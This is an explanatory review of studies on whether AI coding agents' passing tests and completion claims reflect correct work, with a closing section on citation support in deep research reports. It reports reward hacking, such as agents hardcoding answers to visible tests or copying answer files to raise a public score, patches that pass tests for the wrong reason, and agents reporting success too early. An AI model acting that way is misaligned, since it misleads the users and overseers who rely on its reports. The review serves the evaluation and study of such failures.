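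Regehr then asked Codex to repair each fault he found. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 more programs from each generator revealed no miscompilations. Two weeks earlier, Lattner (2026), who built the compiler Clang, had read the code and described in *The Claude C Compiler* several design choices that seemed intended to pass tests. He expected Claude's compiler to generalise poorly beyond its test suite. The errors exposed by the random programs support his prediction, but 11 repairs are few for a compiler of this size. As Regehr points out, the design could have been so specialised to its tests that no such repairs would have worked. His result covers only the part of C that the two generators use.

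### Whether to call it reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues defend the name "reward hacking gap" by arguing that a program that follows the specification would pass both sets of tests. This shows that a program with a gap violates the specification, but not why. Few of the programs they read were deliberate exploits, and many more failed on combinations of features or on unusual inputs. They say that the agent behind the SQL database was not deliberately hacking.

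After their Countdown-Code experiments, Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models ordinary programming exercises with up to three visible tests and the rest hidden. They warn that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. Two programs by Qwen3-8B show why. One exercise asked for a sum calculated from a list of numbers. The model's code checked whether the list was one of the two in the visible tests, returned the known answer if it was, and otherwise returned 0. Another exercise asked for the total time that a series of poison attacks lasts. The model wrote a general method that mishandled overlapping attacks, and the visible tests contained no overlaps.

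Both programs pass one set of tests and fail the other, but Khalifa and colleagues count only the first program as hacking. They had a judge model read the code and look for values copied from the tests or constant answers that could not work in general. Its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with those of human readers, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.60 and 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In EvilGenie, another benchmark for exploits, judge models also detected exploits better than held-out tests did.

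By this standard the table of stored outputs is an exploit and the SQL database is not, though the visible tests may still have influenced the database. An agent whose four separate handlers already pass every visible test gets no signal to rebuild them. Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation by adding combinations of features to the visible tests and leaving the held-out set unchanged. On the SQL task the gap fell from 35 points to 9. (The 35-point starting gap is unrelated to the 35% held-out score of the program described above.) The agents could evidently do more than the single-feature tests required, though a fall of 26 points amounts to only about three of the task's 11 held-out tests.

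The same change widened the gap on the C compiler task by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues think that the larger set of tests made conflicting demands on code whose parts were closely interdependent. On several other tasks the gap hardly moved, which suggests that the combinations themselves were difficult to program. So some of the failures come from missing feedback and others from limited ability. Zhao and colleagues don't report a comparison with agents that had the specification but no tests, which would separate the two causes more clearly.

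### Stronger models

On SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps. Zhao and colleagues measured strength by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Nearly every model scored close to 100% on the visible tests, so the gap is roughly the share of held-out tests that a program fails. The finding therefore shows that stronger models write programs that work better, not that they are less inclined to exploit a check. Strong models can still have large gaps, such as the 43 to 48 points for Claude Opus 4.6.

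A second study, *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026), seems to find the opposite. It reports that more capable agents exploit the visible check more often. The researchers gave agents 34 machine-learning tasks, mostly from the competition site Kaggle, such as building a program to predict house prices or the breed of a dog. The project folder contained a public evaluation file with its correct answers. After each round, a simulated user told the agent its score on that file and demanded a better one, for up to 30 rounds. A private file, which the agent never saw, showed whether the predictions had really improved.

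An agent could raise the public score by copying the answers into its predictions or by training on them. In a task that involved locating characters on page images, Claude Opus 4.6 converted the answers directly into predictions. It received a perfect public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.00. Chen and colleagues counted a run as exploitative if a judge model, GPT-5.4, found such a shortcut in the code of at least one round. Compared with human readers, the judge missed 15 exploits and wrongly reported 2, so the counts are more likely too low than too high.

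The paper reports 403 exploitative runs out of 1,326 in its abstract and results, but 462 in its conclusion. Its other figures fit 403. It gives exploitation rates of 61.0% for the four GPT models and 27.3% for the five Claude models, with 102 runs per model, which implies about 388 exploitative runs. A total of 403 would leave about 15 for the Llama and DeepSeek models, consistent with the paper's description of them as rarely exploiting anything.

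Chen and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.77 between capability and exploitation across the 13 agents, where 1 would mean that the more capable agent always exploits more. This is the highest value they found, and it describes the first five rounds. After all 30 rounds, the correlation was 0.72. Both values would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But 13 agents is a small sample, and four of them are older Llama and DeepSeek models that hardly exploited at all, so part of the correlation may reflect a contrast between older and newer models.

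Their measure of capability is also affected by the exploitation they compare it with. They ranked the agents on each task by their best private score so far and averaged the ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 exploited the labels in 97.1% of its runs but reached only 0.58 on this scale. Many of the GPT runs ended soon after copied answers produced a perfect public score, so the agent had no more rounds to build a better predictor. Exploiting early therefore makes an agent look less capable, and the true relation between capability and exploitation could be stronger than the one they measured.

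The results of the two studies are compatible because they count different things. SpecBench measures how much worse a finished program does on the held-out tests, whatever the reason, and most of those failures are honest mistakes, which become rarer as models improve. Chen and colleagues count the runs in which an agent used answers it had been given, regardless of how much the scores differed. A stronger model can be better both at building a database and at noticing that the answers are in the folder. It would then have a smaller gap on SpecBench but exploit the answers more often when pressed for a better score.

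It is unclear how much the second result reflects a disposition to cheat, because the standard instructions told the agents to improve the score while respecting the task but never forbade them to use the answers. Chen and colleagues repeated three of the tasks with four of the agents, one run each, varying the instructions. All 12 runs were exploitative under the standard instructions. Nine still were when the instructions described the file as a held-out test and asked the agents to treat it as one. An explicit ban on using the answers for training, tuning or prediction reduced the number to one. Such a ban can stop an agent from copying answers, but it would not have helped with the SQL database, where the agent had broken no rule.

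## Coding agents that stop when their own tests pass

The agents in SpecBench worked against tests someone else had written. But many requests come with few tests or none, so the agent writes its own and reports that the work is complete once they pass. In three benchmarks from October and November 2026, agents' work failed hidden tests nearly as often when the agent's own tests had passed or its final report was confident as it did overall.

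### How a misreading passes its own test

An agent has to interpret the request before it writes any code. If it misunderstands a rule, it writes code for the wrong rule and then a test that expects the wrong result, so the test passes. Such a test can still catch code that does something the agent didn't intend, but it can't catch the agent's misunderstanding of the request.

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) describe an agent that changed its code to fit a mistaken test it had written itself. The agent, running on Qwen 3.8 Max, was building a mail server. In IMAP, a protocol for handling mail stored on a server, the MOVE command names the messages first and the destination folder second. The agent reversed this order to match its test, even though the standard that defines the order was in its project folder.

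In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had four models write test suites from a specification alone, then ran the suites on a correct program by the project's developers instead of the models' own code. Depending on the model, only 30 to 56% of the suites accepted the correct program. The suites rejected 13 to 84% of wrong programs, though these figures are rough because they come from only 7 to 20 projects per model. A suite may reject a correct program because the model misread the specification or tested for a detail the specification leaves open. An agent won't find either fault by running the suite on its own code, because it wrote the code and the tests with the same expectations.

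### Reports of completion

Multi-step SWE has 69 tasks with 574 steps in all. Each task takes one software project through 5 to 15 steps, such as extending an interpreter for the Lua language from version 5.1 to 5.5, and each step starts from the code the agent left behind. The agent gets two to four hours per step and often some public tests. It then earns credit for the step only if its code passes every check in a hidden verifier. Zeng and colleagues ran nine models four times on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 57% of its steps but completing the whole task in 18.5% of its runs.

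Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify the final reports from 2,157 steps by what the agent claimed. They did not show it which model had written each report or whether the step had passed. When it classified 209 of the reports again, it gave the same label about 95% of the time. This shows that the labels are consistent but doesn't test whether they are correct. Opus 5.5 had also written some of the reports it classified.

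Agents reported completion and named no shortcoming in 73% of the steps that passed and 52% of those that failed. Because most steps failed, most of these claims were wrong. The verifier failed 57% of the steps with such a claim, compared with 65% of all steps. For Claude Opus 5.5, it failed 26% of the steps with such a claim and 43% of all steps. For Grok 4.7, it failed 82% of the steps with such a claim and 86% of all steps.

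The agents rarely ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit, and for six of the models the median failed step left 77 to 93 minutes unused. In about a quarter of failed steps, the agent named a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway. When the same model worked on the same step, passing and failing attempts took about the same amount of time.

One run by Claude Fable 5.1 shows how an agent can stop too early. The task was to build a layout engine for CSS, the language that describes the appearance of web pages. The engine computes the size and position of each element on a page. The agent's engine passed every public test but gave the wrong size to floats, which are elements that sit at one side while text flows around them. Only 2 public tests covered float layout, compared with 22 hidden tests. Zeng and colleagues don't report how many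 of the 22 the engine failed, but failing one was enough to fail the step.

The 57% figure overstates how often the code was faulty, because some of the mistaken claims were about correct programs that missed a speed target. In about a fifth of the steps, the agent had to speed up a software library, and the verifier failed any result that did not beat the reference solution's speedup. Of the optimisation steps that failed, 88% produced correct output but were too slow.

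### Green tests on broken foundations

A second benchmark, *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), recorded the agents' own test results. It followed ten agents through 73 tasks. Each task develops one feature of an open-source project over 2 to 10 stages. Hidden tests graded every stage, but the agents never saw the results and continued from whatever code they had.

In 74% of the stages, the agent's last run of its own tests passed. Of these stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4% of all stages. Of the stages that followed a failed stage and ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests.

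That low figure is mostly due to the code the agent was building on, not to its new tests. Of all stages that followed a failure, 22.6% passed, only two points below the rate for those with a green self-test. After a successful stage, 71.3% of stages with a green self-test passed, compared with 70.2% of all stages. In 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier fault, and its new tests seldom covered the earlier stage. Agents noticed the fault in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

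Agents ended 367 stages on a failing self-test. In 321 of them, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. Agents could have checked this by running the same test on the code from before the change, but they did so in only 23 of the 321 stages and guessed in the rest. Many of the dismissals may still have been correct, because 45% of the stages that ended on a failing self-test passed the hidden tests.

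Broader self-tests were somewhat more reliable. On FeatureArc, Wang and colleagues compared agents working on the same stage of the same task. When the agents' checks covered every acceptance criterion in the request, 50.4% passed the hidden tests, against 38.5% when the checks covered only some. But a test can cover a criterion and still check for the wrong result. In 239 stages, the agent started from working code, covered all the criteria and finished with a passing test, yet failed the hidden tests. Just over half of these failures came from wrong logic or a misread specification, and about a quarter from a missed case or an incomplete implementation.

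The hidden tests seem to have been fair in these cases. One of the researchers read 60 of the cases and looked for the basis of the first expectation that the agent's code did not meet. The specifications stated it in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and the existing project implied it in the other 14.

Self-tests also easily miss wrong names, because they call each function by whatever name the agent gave it. In 236 of the 1,304 stages that failed, the hidden tests could not compile with the agent's code, most often because a function they needed was missing or took a different type of input. About three quarters of the missing names appeared in a specification the agent had received.

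Hidden tests determine the pass rates, but three models labelled what agents noticed, covered or dismissed by majority vote. One of the three, Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also one of the agents tested. A researcher who labelled 180 stages without seeing the models' answers agreed with them in about 90% of cases or more.

### Showing the agent its earlier tests

Cuadron and Gupta's BOBA-Bench uses much smaller requests than Multi-step SWE, and agents complete most of them. It has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, with no memory of the previous ones, but continues from the code they produced. Hidden tests check the new behaviour and whether everything that worked before still works.

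Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Of the submissions that failed, 59% had followed a passing run. These failures include forgotten requirements, wrong logic, damage to older features and some false rejections. When a model reran failures that looked suspicious, it attributed 795 of the 4,787 to a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it.

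A model sorted the failures by cause, and damage to older features was the most common cause of a chain's first failure. The agent had usually written the damaged feature itself. In one chain, GPT-5.6 added some decorators, which are functions that modify other functions, and a later request required it to change them. It searched the project's history for behaviour it should preserve, saw that the decorators had only appeared in the latest change, and concluded that nobody could depend on them yet. It redesigned them, and two hidden tests from the earlier request then failed.

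Existing tests can reveal such damage to an agent if they remain in the project. Cuadron and Gupta measured this by giving agents code that already passed the developers' tests for all earlier requests. One version of the project folder included those tests, and the other left them out. The tests for the new request were hidden in both.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 each succeeded on the new request 4 to 5 percentage points more often when they had the earlier tests. Without those tests, the two models completed about 93 to 95% of the requests, so the tests probably prevented more than half of the remaining failures. The gain was similar whether the agent or the project's developers had written the earlier code. Part of the gain came from names and conventions that the visible tests revealed and the next hidden tests relied on, rather than from better checking. Technical problems made the results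 of two other models unusable for this comparison.

### Passing for the wrong reason

Even a test that the agent didn't write can pass for a reason unrelated to the request. Gao (2026) traced several such cases in detail in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, a study of 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks by two small open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2.

One task concerned a wrapper, the object in Django that passes a program's messages to the screen or a file. Programs often collect text before sending it, and calling flush sends it immediately. The bug was that calling flush on the wrapper did not flush the output behind it. The test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text and then checked whether the output had received a flush at any point.

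Qwen changed the write command so that every write also triggered a flush, and the original test passed even though calling flush directly still did nothing. Gao showed this with a second test that cleared the record of flushes after a write and then called flush, and Qwen's patch failed. The patch also caused an error with outputs that accepted text but had no flush command, although these had worked before. Devstral made flush itself work and passed both tests.

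Gao found a similar problem in scripts that agents wrote themselves. In five cases from a large collection of submitted patches, the agent's script tested a simulation of the project's code instead of the code itself. All five scripts passed on the original, buggy code, and proper tests rejected all five patches. Two of the agents submitted their work after the simulation succeeded. Running each script before changing the code would have shown that it could not detect the bug.

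In a separate experiment, Gao gave two models records of test runs and asked them to report the results and what those results established. The models delivered 122 verdicts, all correct, but only 95 of the 128 requested responses also got the facts right and claimed no more than the tests had shown.

Gao does not estimate how often agents make these mistakes, and counts the flush patch as one case even though Qwen produced it twice. Giving agents additional diagnostic notes did not consistently improve their repairs.

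### What the passing runs did differently

In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines the expected result. When an agent writes a test from its own reading of the request, that reading is the oracle. Zeng and colleagues compared passing and failing runs of the same steps and found that the main difference was that the passing runs used an oracle independent of the agent's reading.

One such oracle is an independent conformance suite, which tests whether a program follows a standard. In a task on TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, Claude Opus 5.5 found and built BoGo, a conformance suite from Google's BoringSSL project. It then fixed the bugs BoGo exposed and passed the task. In a run that failed, Gemini 4 Argon tested its program only against OpenSSL, another widely used TLS program. OpenSSL is also independent of the agent, so independence alone is not enough. Connecting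 successfully to one ordinary program probably tests far fewer of the standard's rules than a conformance suite does.

An agent can also use a differential comparison, running two versions that should agree and investigating any difference. DWARF is a format that compilers use to store debugging information, and its versions 4 and 5 encode some of it differently. In a task to build a DWARF reader, a passing run compiled the same programs in both versions and compared the results. This comparison exposes an error in reading the lists of memory ranges that a piece of code occupies. A failing run by Claude Fable 5.1 left that error in place.

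In a third example, a task to modernise an old application, GPT-6 Astra upgraded Guice, a Java library that connects a program's components, although nobody had asked for this. The upgrade changed how the application handled two web requests, and the run failed. In a passing run, the agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade.

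Old behaviour is a reliable oracle only if it was correct. In another task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's program returned "not a number" where the documentation specified 0. The agent accepted the result because the previous release's code did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left. Zeng and colleagues chose all these examples after they knew the outcomes, and they don't report how often failing runs also used an independent oracle, so the examples show how such checks find errors but not how much they would raise the pass rate.

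Asking another model to review the code is no substitute for such an oracle. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models judge wrong and correct programs for the same requests. Seven accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong programs, and the other three, all GPT models, rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. The GPT models accepted 68 to 82% of their own wrong programs, but only 37 to 52% of those by other models. This may be because a model misreads a request the same way when writing and when judging the code, or because it prefers its own style of code.

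Agents could often repair a mistake once they were told it existed. Cuadron and Gupta told agents that verification had failed, without saying what was wrong, and allowed one repair. The agents fixed 28 to 60% of the newly failing tests, depending on the model. Without the message, they fixed 8 to 30% during the next request. Sending this message after every failed request raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, but the additional repairs also broke working features in more chains.

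### How much a passing self-test tells

The figures support the view that self-tests and completion claims still carry some information. The table compares the overall failure rate on the hidden tests with the rate when the agent had passed its own tests or claimed to be done.

| Benchmark and sign of success | Failed after this sign | Failed overall |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step SWE, completion claim without a shortcoming | 57% | 65% |
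| The same, Claude Opus 5.5 only | 26% | 43% |
| The same, Grok 4.7 only | 82% | 86% |
| FeatureArc, green self-test | 47% | 50% |
| The same, after a passed stage | 29% | 30% |
| The same, after a failed stage | 76% | 77% |
| BOBA-Bench, passing local run | 8.3% | 8.6% |

Comparing work that carried a sign of success with all work slightly understates how informative the sign is, because the overall rate includes the work that carried it. On Multi-step SWE, the published percentages imply that steps without a clean completion claim failed about 77% of the time, 20 percentage points more often than steps with one. A clean claim roughly doubles the odds that a step by Claude Opus 5.5 has passed and raises the odds for Grok 4.7 by about a third. Test results make a much smaller difference. On BOBA-Bench, the failure rate works out to about 9% without a passing local run, compared with 8.3%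 with one. On FeatureArc, when agents worked on the same stage, 52.9% of those with a passing self-test passed the hidden tests, compared with 47.9% of those with a failing one.

An agent's claim that it has finished may be more informative than a test result because the agent can consider problems that its tests don't cover. Claude Opus 5.5 named an unresolved problem in 68% of its failed steps, while no model outside the Claude family did so in more than 37%. When Opus 5.5 reports no problems, that is therefore stronger evidence that the step succeeded.

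Writing tests may still be useful despite these figures. An agent that tests as it works fixes the errors its tests reveal, so nearly all its tests pass by the end. The final test results may then be a poor guide to the remaining errors, even if testing has removed many others. Measuring that benefit would require comparing agents that can run tests with agents that can't, and none of the three benchmarks includes such a comparison.

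## What maintainers and later use say about code that passed its tests

In an open-source project, maintainers review each proposed change and either merge it into the project's main version or send it back. Their review can catch faults that the tests miss, but they may also reject a working patch because it is clumsy or undocumented, and such a patch is not a false pass.

### Eighteen tasks from two projects

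METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared tests with human review in August 2025. It used 18 past tasks from open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and 3 from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model that is now several generations old. It received the issue for each task but not the tests the developers had written for their own solution.

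The agent's code passed all of those tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 points either way. Staff at METR then read one run for each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of these 15 patches had passed the tests. The reviewers looked for five kinds of fault:

| Fault | Among 11 patches that failed the tests | Among 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
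| Too few tests of its own | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or wrong | 8 of 9 | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems of code quality | 7 | 2 |

So only one of the four passing patches was strictly a false pass. One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji, some of which are several characters long. The agent's function behaved exactly like the human-written one, but it was longer, repeated some checks needlessly and didn't use a counting function the library already had. It also lacked adequate tests and documentation. The reviewers thought a person would need 15 minutes to fix this.

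Repairing the four passing patches would take an estimated 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the developers had taken for a whole task. METR calls these estimates very rough. Four patches are too few to show how often passing code is broken, and both projects have stricter standards than most software needs.

### Maintainers review patches that passed SWE-bench

*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026; "PRs" are pull requests) used real maintainers and far more patches. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches by five models. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The per-model counts add up to 265 patches that had passed SWE-bench's grader, which runs the developers' tests. Nobody told the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch.

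The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human reference patches and accepted 68% of them, although the projects had merged them all. Some rejections must therefore reflect individual taste or changed standards. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%. After this correction, the models scored 24.2 points lower with the maintainers than with the grader, compared with 34.9 points before it.

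Together, the two differences imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the grader and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all attempts. Maintainers would thus have accepted about 40% of the passing patches, compared with 68% of the human ones.

The correction is imprecise because it rests on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the corrected difference between about 15 and 29 points. The published margin of error does not include this uncertainty. A maintainer may also have recognised a patch that the project had already merged, which would make the human rate too high. The models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after reviewers comment. METR therefore does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable patches, and it expects that better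 instructions would remove many of the faults.

The corrected difference was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. Pytest had a single reviewer, so that figure may partly reflect one person's standards.

### Broken code and unwelcome code

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and some fell short only in quality, such as by being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. Only the first two kinds of rejection reveal false passes. Missing tests did not count against a patch because METR had asked the maintainers to overlook them.

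The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the grader passed with only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Claude models.

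The studies that added tests to SWE-bench Verified found that 8 to 20% of passing patches were wrong. If a similar share were wrong here, broken code would explain at most about a third of the rejections, although maintainers may notice faults that the added tests miss. The 24-point difference is therefore better evidence of how much work remained before a project could use the code than of how much of the code was broken.

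That work greatly changes estimates of what a model can do alone. METR estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when the grader judged success and 8 minutes when the maintainers did. Both estimates are uncertain because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length.

Evidence on newer models is more limited. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a company blog post, describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers helped define what they would merge. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest group of tasks. The post infers that maintainers would reject the other 86.6% of its patches, but these tasks were deliberately hard, so the score doesn't show how often maintainers would reject its patches for ordinary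 work.

*SecProbe* (2026) comes closer to counting strict false passes, though only for security repairs. Of 100 patches that passed tests based on known attacks, experts judged that 8 didn't fully enforce the security requirement. The experts seem to have read only patches on which two automated ratings differed sharply, so the true number may be higher.

### What developers object to while they work

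Developers usually try out an agent's code soon after it reports success. Their complaints are another check on the code, and some are recorded in chat logs. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. They had GPT-5.4 pick out episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass discarded almost half as unsupported by the log, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and found 93% to be genuine.

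An episode can belong to several groups. In 38% of the episodes, the largest group, the agent ignored an explicit instruction. In 18%, it wrote faulty code. In 23%, it misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. For example, it might say that a button now worked, and the developer would reply that it still failed. That 23% amounts to about 3,600 inaccurate reports, or one for every six sessions, though a few troubled sessions may contain many of them. Faulty code and inaccurate reports appeared in the same session about 20% more often than expected by chance.

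In 90.5% of these episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build, and 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. The damage may have stayed small because someone was watching. Where the log recorded how a problem ended, the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 3% of cases, and in 91% it did so only after the developer objected.

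Developers objected less often over time, relative to the number of messages they sent, but a growing share of their objections concerned inaccurate reports. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that honest reporting is improving more slowly than coding. The evidence for this is weak, because the increase was not statistically significant for either code editors or command-line terminals when they analysed the two separately. Part of the overall increase may come from the growing number of terminal sessions, where inaccurate reports were more common throughout.

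The logs cannot show how often code that seemed finished was wrong, because a fault is counted only if the developer noticed it and complained in the chat. The count leaves out small errors that developers fixed without comment and errors they never found.

### Twice the pull requests and a flat revert rate

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized software company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

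Over the same period, the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review grew from 19% to 84%.

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. If weaker review had let many more defective changes through, developers would probably have had to revert more of them. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. These figures are real evidence against alarm. The company's customers use the software in their daily business, so widespread serious breakage would be hard to hide for months.

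A revert rate only counts faults that someone notices and chooses to undo. It misses wrong results that no customer reports, security holes that nobody has exploited yet, and code that works today but will be hard to change next year. Rapid growth in the number of changes also lowers the rate artificially, because this month's reverts often undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer of them. The merge rate is even less informative, because the review that decides what gets merged had become more lenient.

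Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He et al. estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests and 1.4-fold for reverts. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

They did look for a sign of the latter. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature. The differences, 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points, were not statistically significant. But the published significance levels imply a margin of error of about two points, so the test could easily have missed a small increase in faults. It also didn't account for whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

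### Fixes that follow a merge

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, traced bug fixes back to particular changes. They studied merged pull requests by five agents, including Devin and OpenAI's Codex, in popular open-source projects, mostly from the first half of 2025. For each pull request, they searched the next 30 days for a bug fix that edited at least one of the same files. Human annotators and a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then decided whether the fix repaired a problem the pull request had introduced.

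Without this last step, the agents' code would have looked about five times as faulty. Of all the agent changes, 22.9% had a later bug fix in the same files, but only 4.5% had one that repaired the change itself.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent and human changes from the same period. Developers or agents had to repair 3.68% of 2,012 agent changes and 2.34% of 4,063 human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent changes as for human ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The relative difference is substantial, but the absolute difference is 1.34 percentage points, too small for the test at He's company to have detected reliably.

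More repairs don't necessarily mean more faults. Agents opened about 70% of the repairs to their own changes, and a team that can hand a repair to an agent may fix small problems that another team would leave alone. The study also does not count repairs in other files or those that took longer than 30 days. Its agents are more than a year old, so the 1.62 figure may not hold for current ones.

Other work on merged code describes the faults but doesn't establish how common they are. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Bavota, 2026) draws on developers' fixes, chat logs and interviews to list 87 kinds of problem, many of which are not functional bugs. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automatic code analyser on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. The analyser mostly flagged poorly structured code. It flagged actual bugs less often, but these were often severe. In the trade press, *AI code causes real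 world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code, though one outage in thousands of changes would be enough for an organisation to be counted.

The most direct test of merged code is *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which reran 30 changes that agents had written to make programs faster and that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Tests accompanied 28 of the changes, but for 17 of those the tests also passed on the old code, so they would have passed even if the agent had changed nothing.

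## Research reports whose citations do not support their claims

Readers can't test a research report by running it, as a developer can with a program, so they mostly judge it by its footnotes. Few of them read the cited pages, since they asked an agent for the report to avoid reading them all.

### How an agent writes a cited report

A deep research agent is a retrieval agent that searches the web many times for a single request and writes a long report with citations. Suppose someone asks one whether a four-day working week raises productivity. The work typically goes through six stages, and support can get lost at each of them:

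1. The agent plans by dividing the question into parts. If its outline already contains the heading "Productivity gains", the later stages will look for gains.
2. It searches. Search tools often rank pages by their similarity to the query, so a page can rank highly whether it reports a gain, denies one or only mentions the idea.
3. It reads, often only a short extract of each page. The sentence that limits a finding to one company may lie outside the extract.
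4. It takes notes. When it summarises several pages at once, a figure from one page can end up beside the link to another.
5. It writes the report from the notes. It may add a detail from memory or turn "may raise" into "raises".
6. It attaches citations. It can leave one out, or put one at the end of a paragraph whose source covers only the last sentence.

The weakness of similarity search is a main theme of the position paper *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026). In one of its examples, the chemistry agent ChemCrow planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. Some systems add a reviewer agent to catch such errors. Rasheed and colleagues point out that the reviewer often works from the same notes as the writer, so it can check the report against those notes but cannot tell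 whether they match the sources.

Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, varied only how much text from each source was given to a small model that runs on a laptop, which wrote briefs on 63 research questions. The sources supported 45% of the claims that cited them when the model was given 400 characters per source, and 58% when it was given 1,500. Chaganti then replaced the model's own search results with the papers that human researchers had cited on each question. With 1,500 characters per source, the share was again 58%, so better sources did not make the model's claims about them more accurate. Larger models may use their sources better.

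### Four questions about a citation

A reader can ask four questions about a citation, each of which takes more work to answer than the one before:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does the link open?
3. Is the page on the topic of the claim?
4. Does its text support the claim?

A program can make a good guess at the first question and answer the second. A person can usually settle the third by glancing at the page, but must read it to answer the fourth.

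The usual measures for the fourth question come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Let φ(text, claim) be 1 if the text supports the claim and 0 otherwise, and let C be all the passages cited for the claim.

- A claim counts as supported if it has at least one citation and φ(all of C joined together, claim) = 1.
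- A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, claim) = 0 and φ(C without c, claim) = 1. In other words, it does not support the claim by itself, and the other citations support the claim without it.
- A citation counts as good if its claim is supported and the citation is not irrelevant.

The two measures are then:

citation recall = supported claims ÷ all claims

citation precision = good citations ÷ all citations

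In an invented example, a report has 10 claims and 12 citations, and every link opens. Claim 7 is that one company sold more than another. One cited source gives the first company's sales, another gives the second company's, and a third is a general profile without sales figures.

| Claim | Citations | Supported? | Good citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 1 each | Yes | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | Yes, by two of them together | 2 |
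| 8 | 2 | No | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | No | 0 |
| 10 | None | No | 0 |

Citation recall is 7 ÷ 10, or 70%, and citation precision is 8 ÷ 12, or 67%. Someone who only clicked on the links would have passed all 12 citations, for a score 33 points above the actual precision.

Neither measure shows whether the report is good. Gao and colleagues tested an exploit that copied the first passage the search returned and cited that passage as its source, and it scored almost perfectly on both measures. ALCE therefore also scores how fluent an answer is and how many of the right facts it contains, and the copied passage did badly on fluency. When ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered "why" and "how" questions from an internet forum in 2023, about half of their statements lacked full support from their citations.

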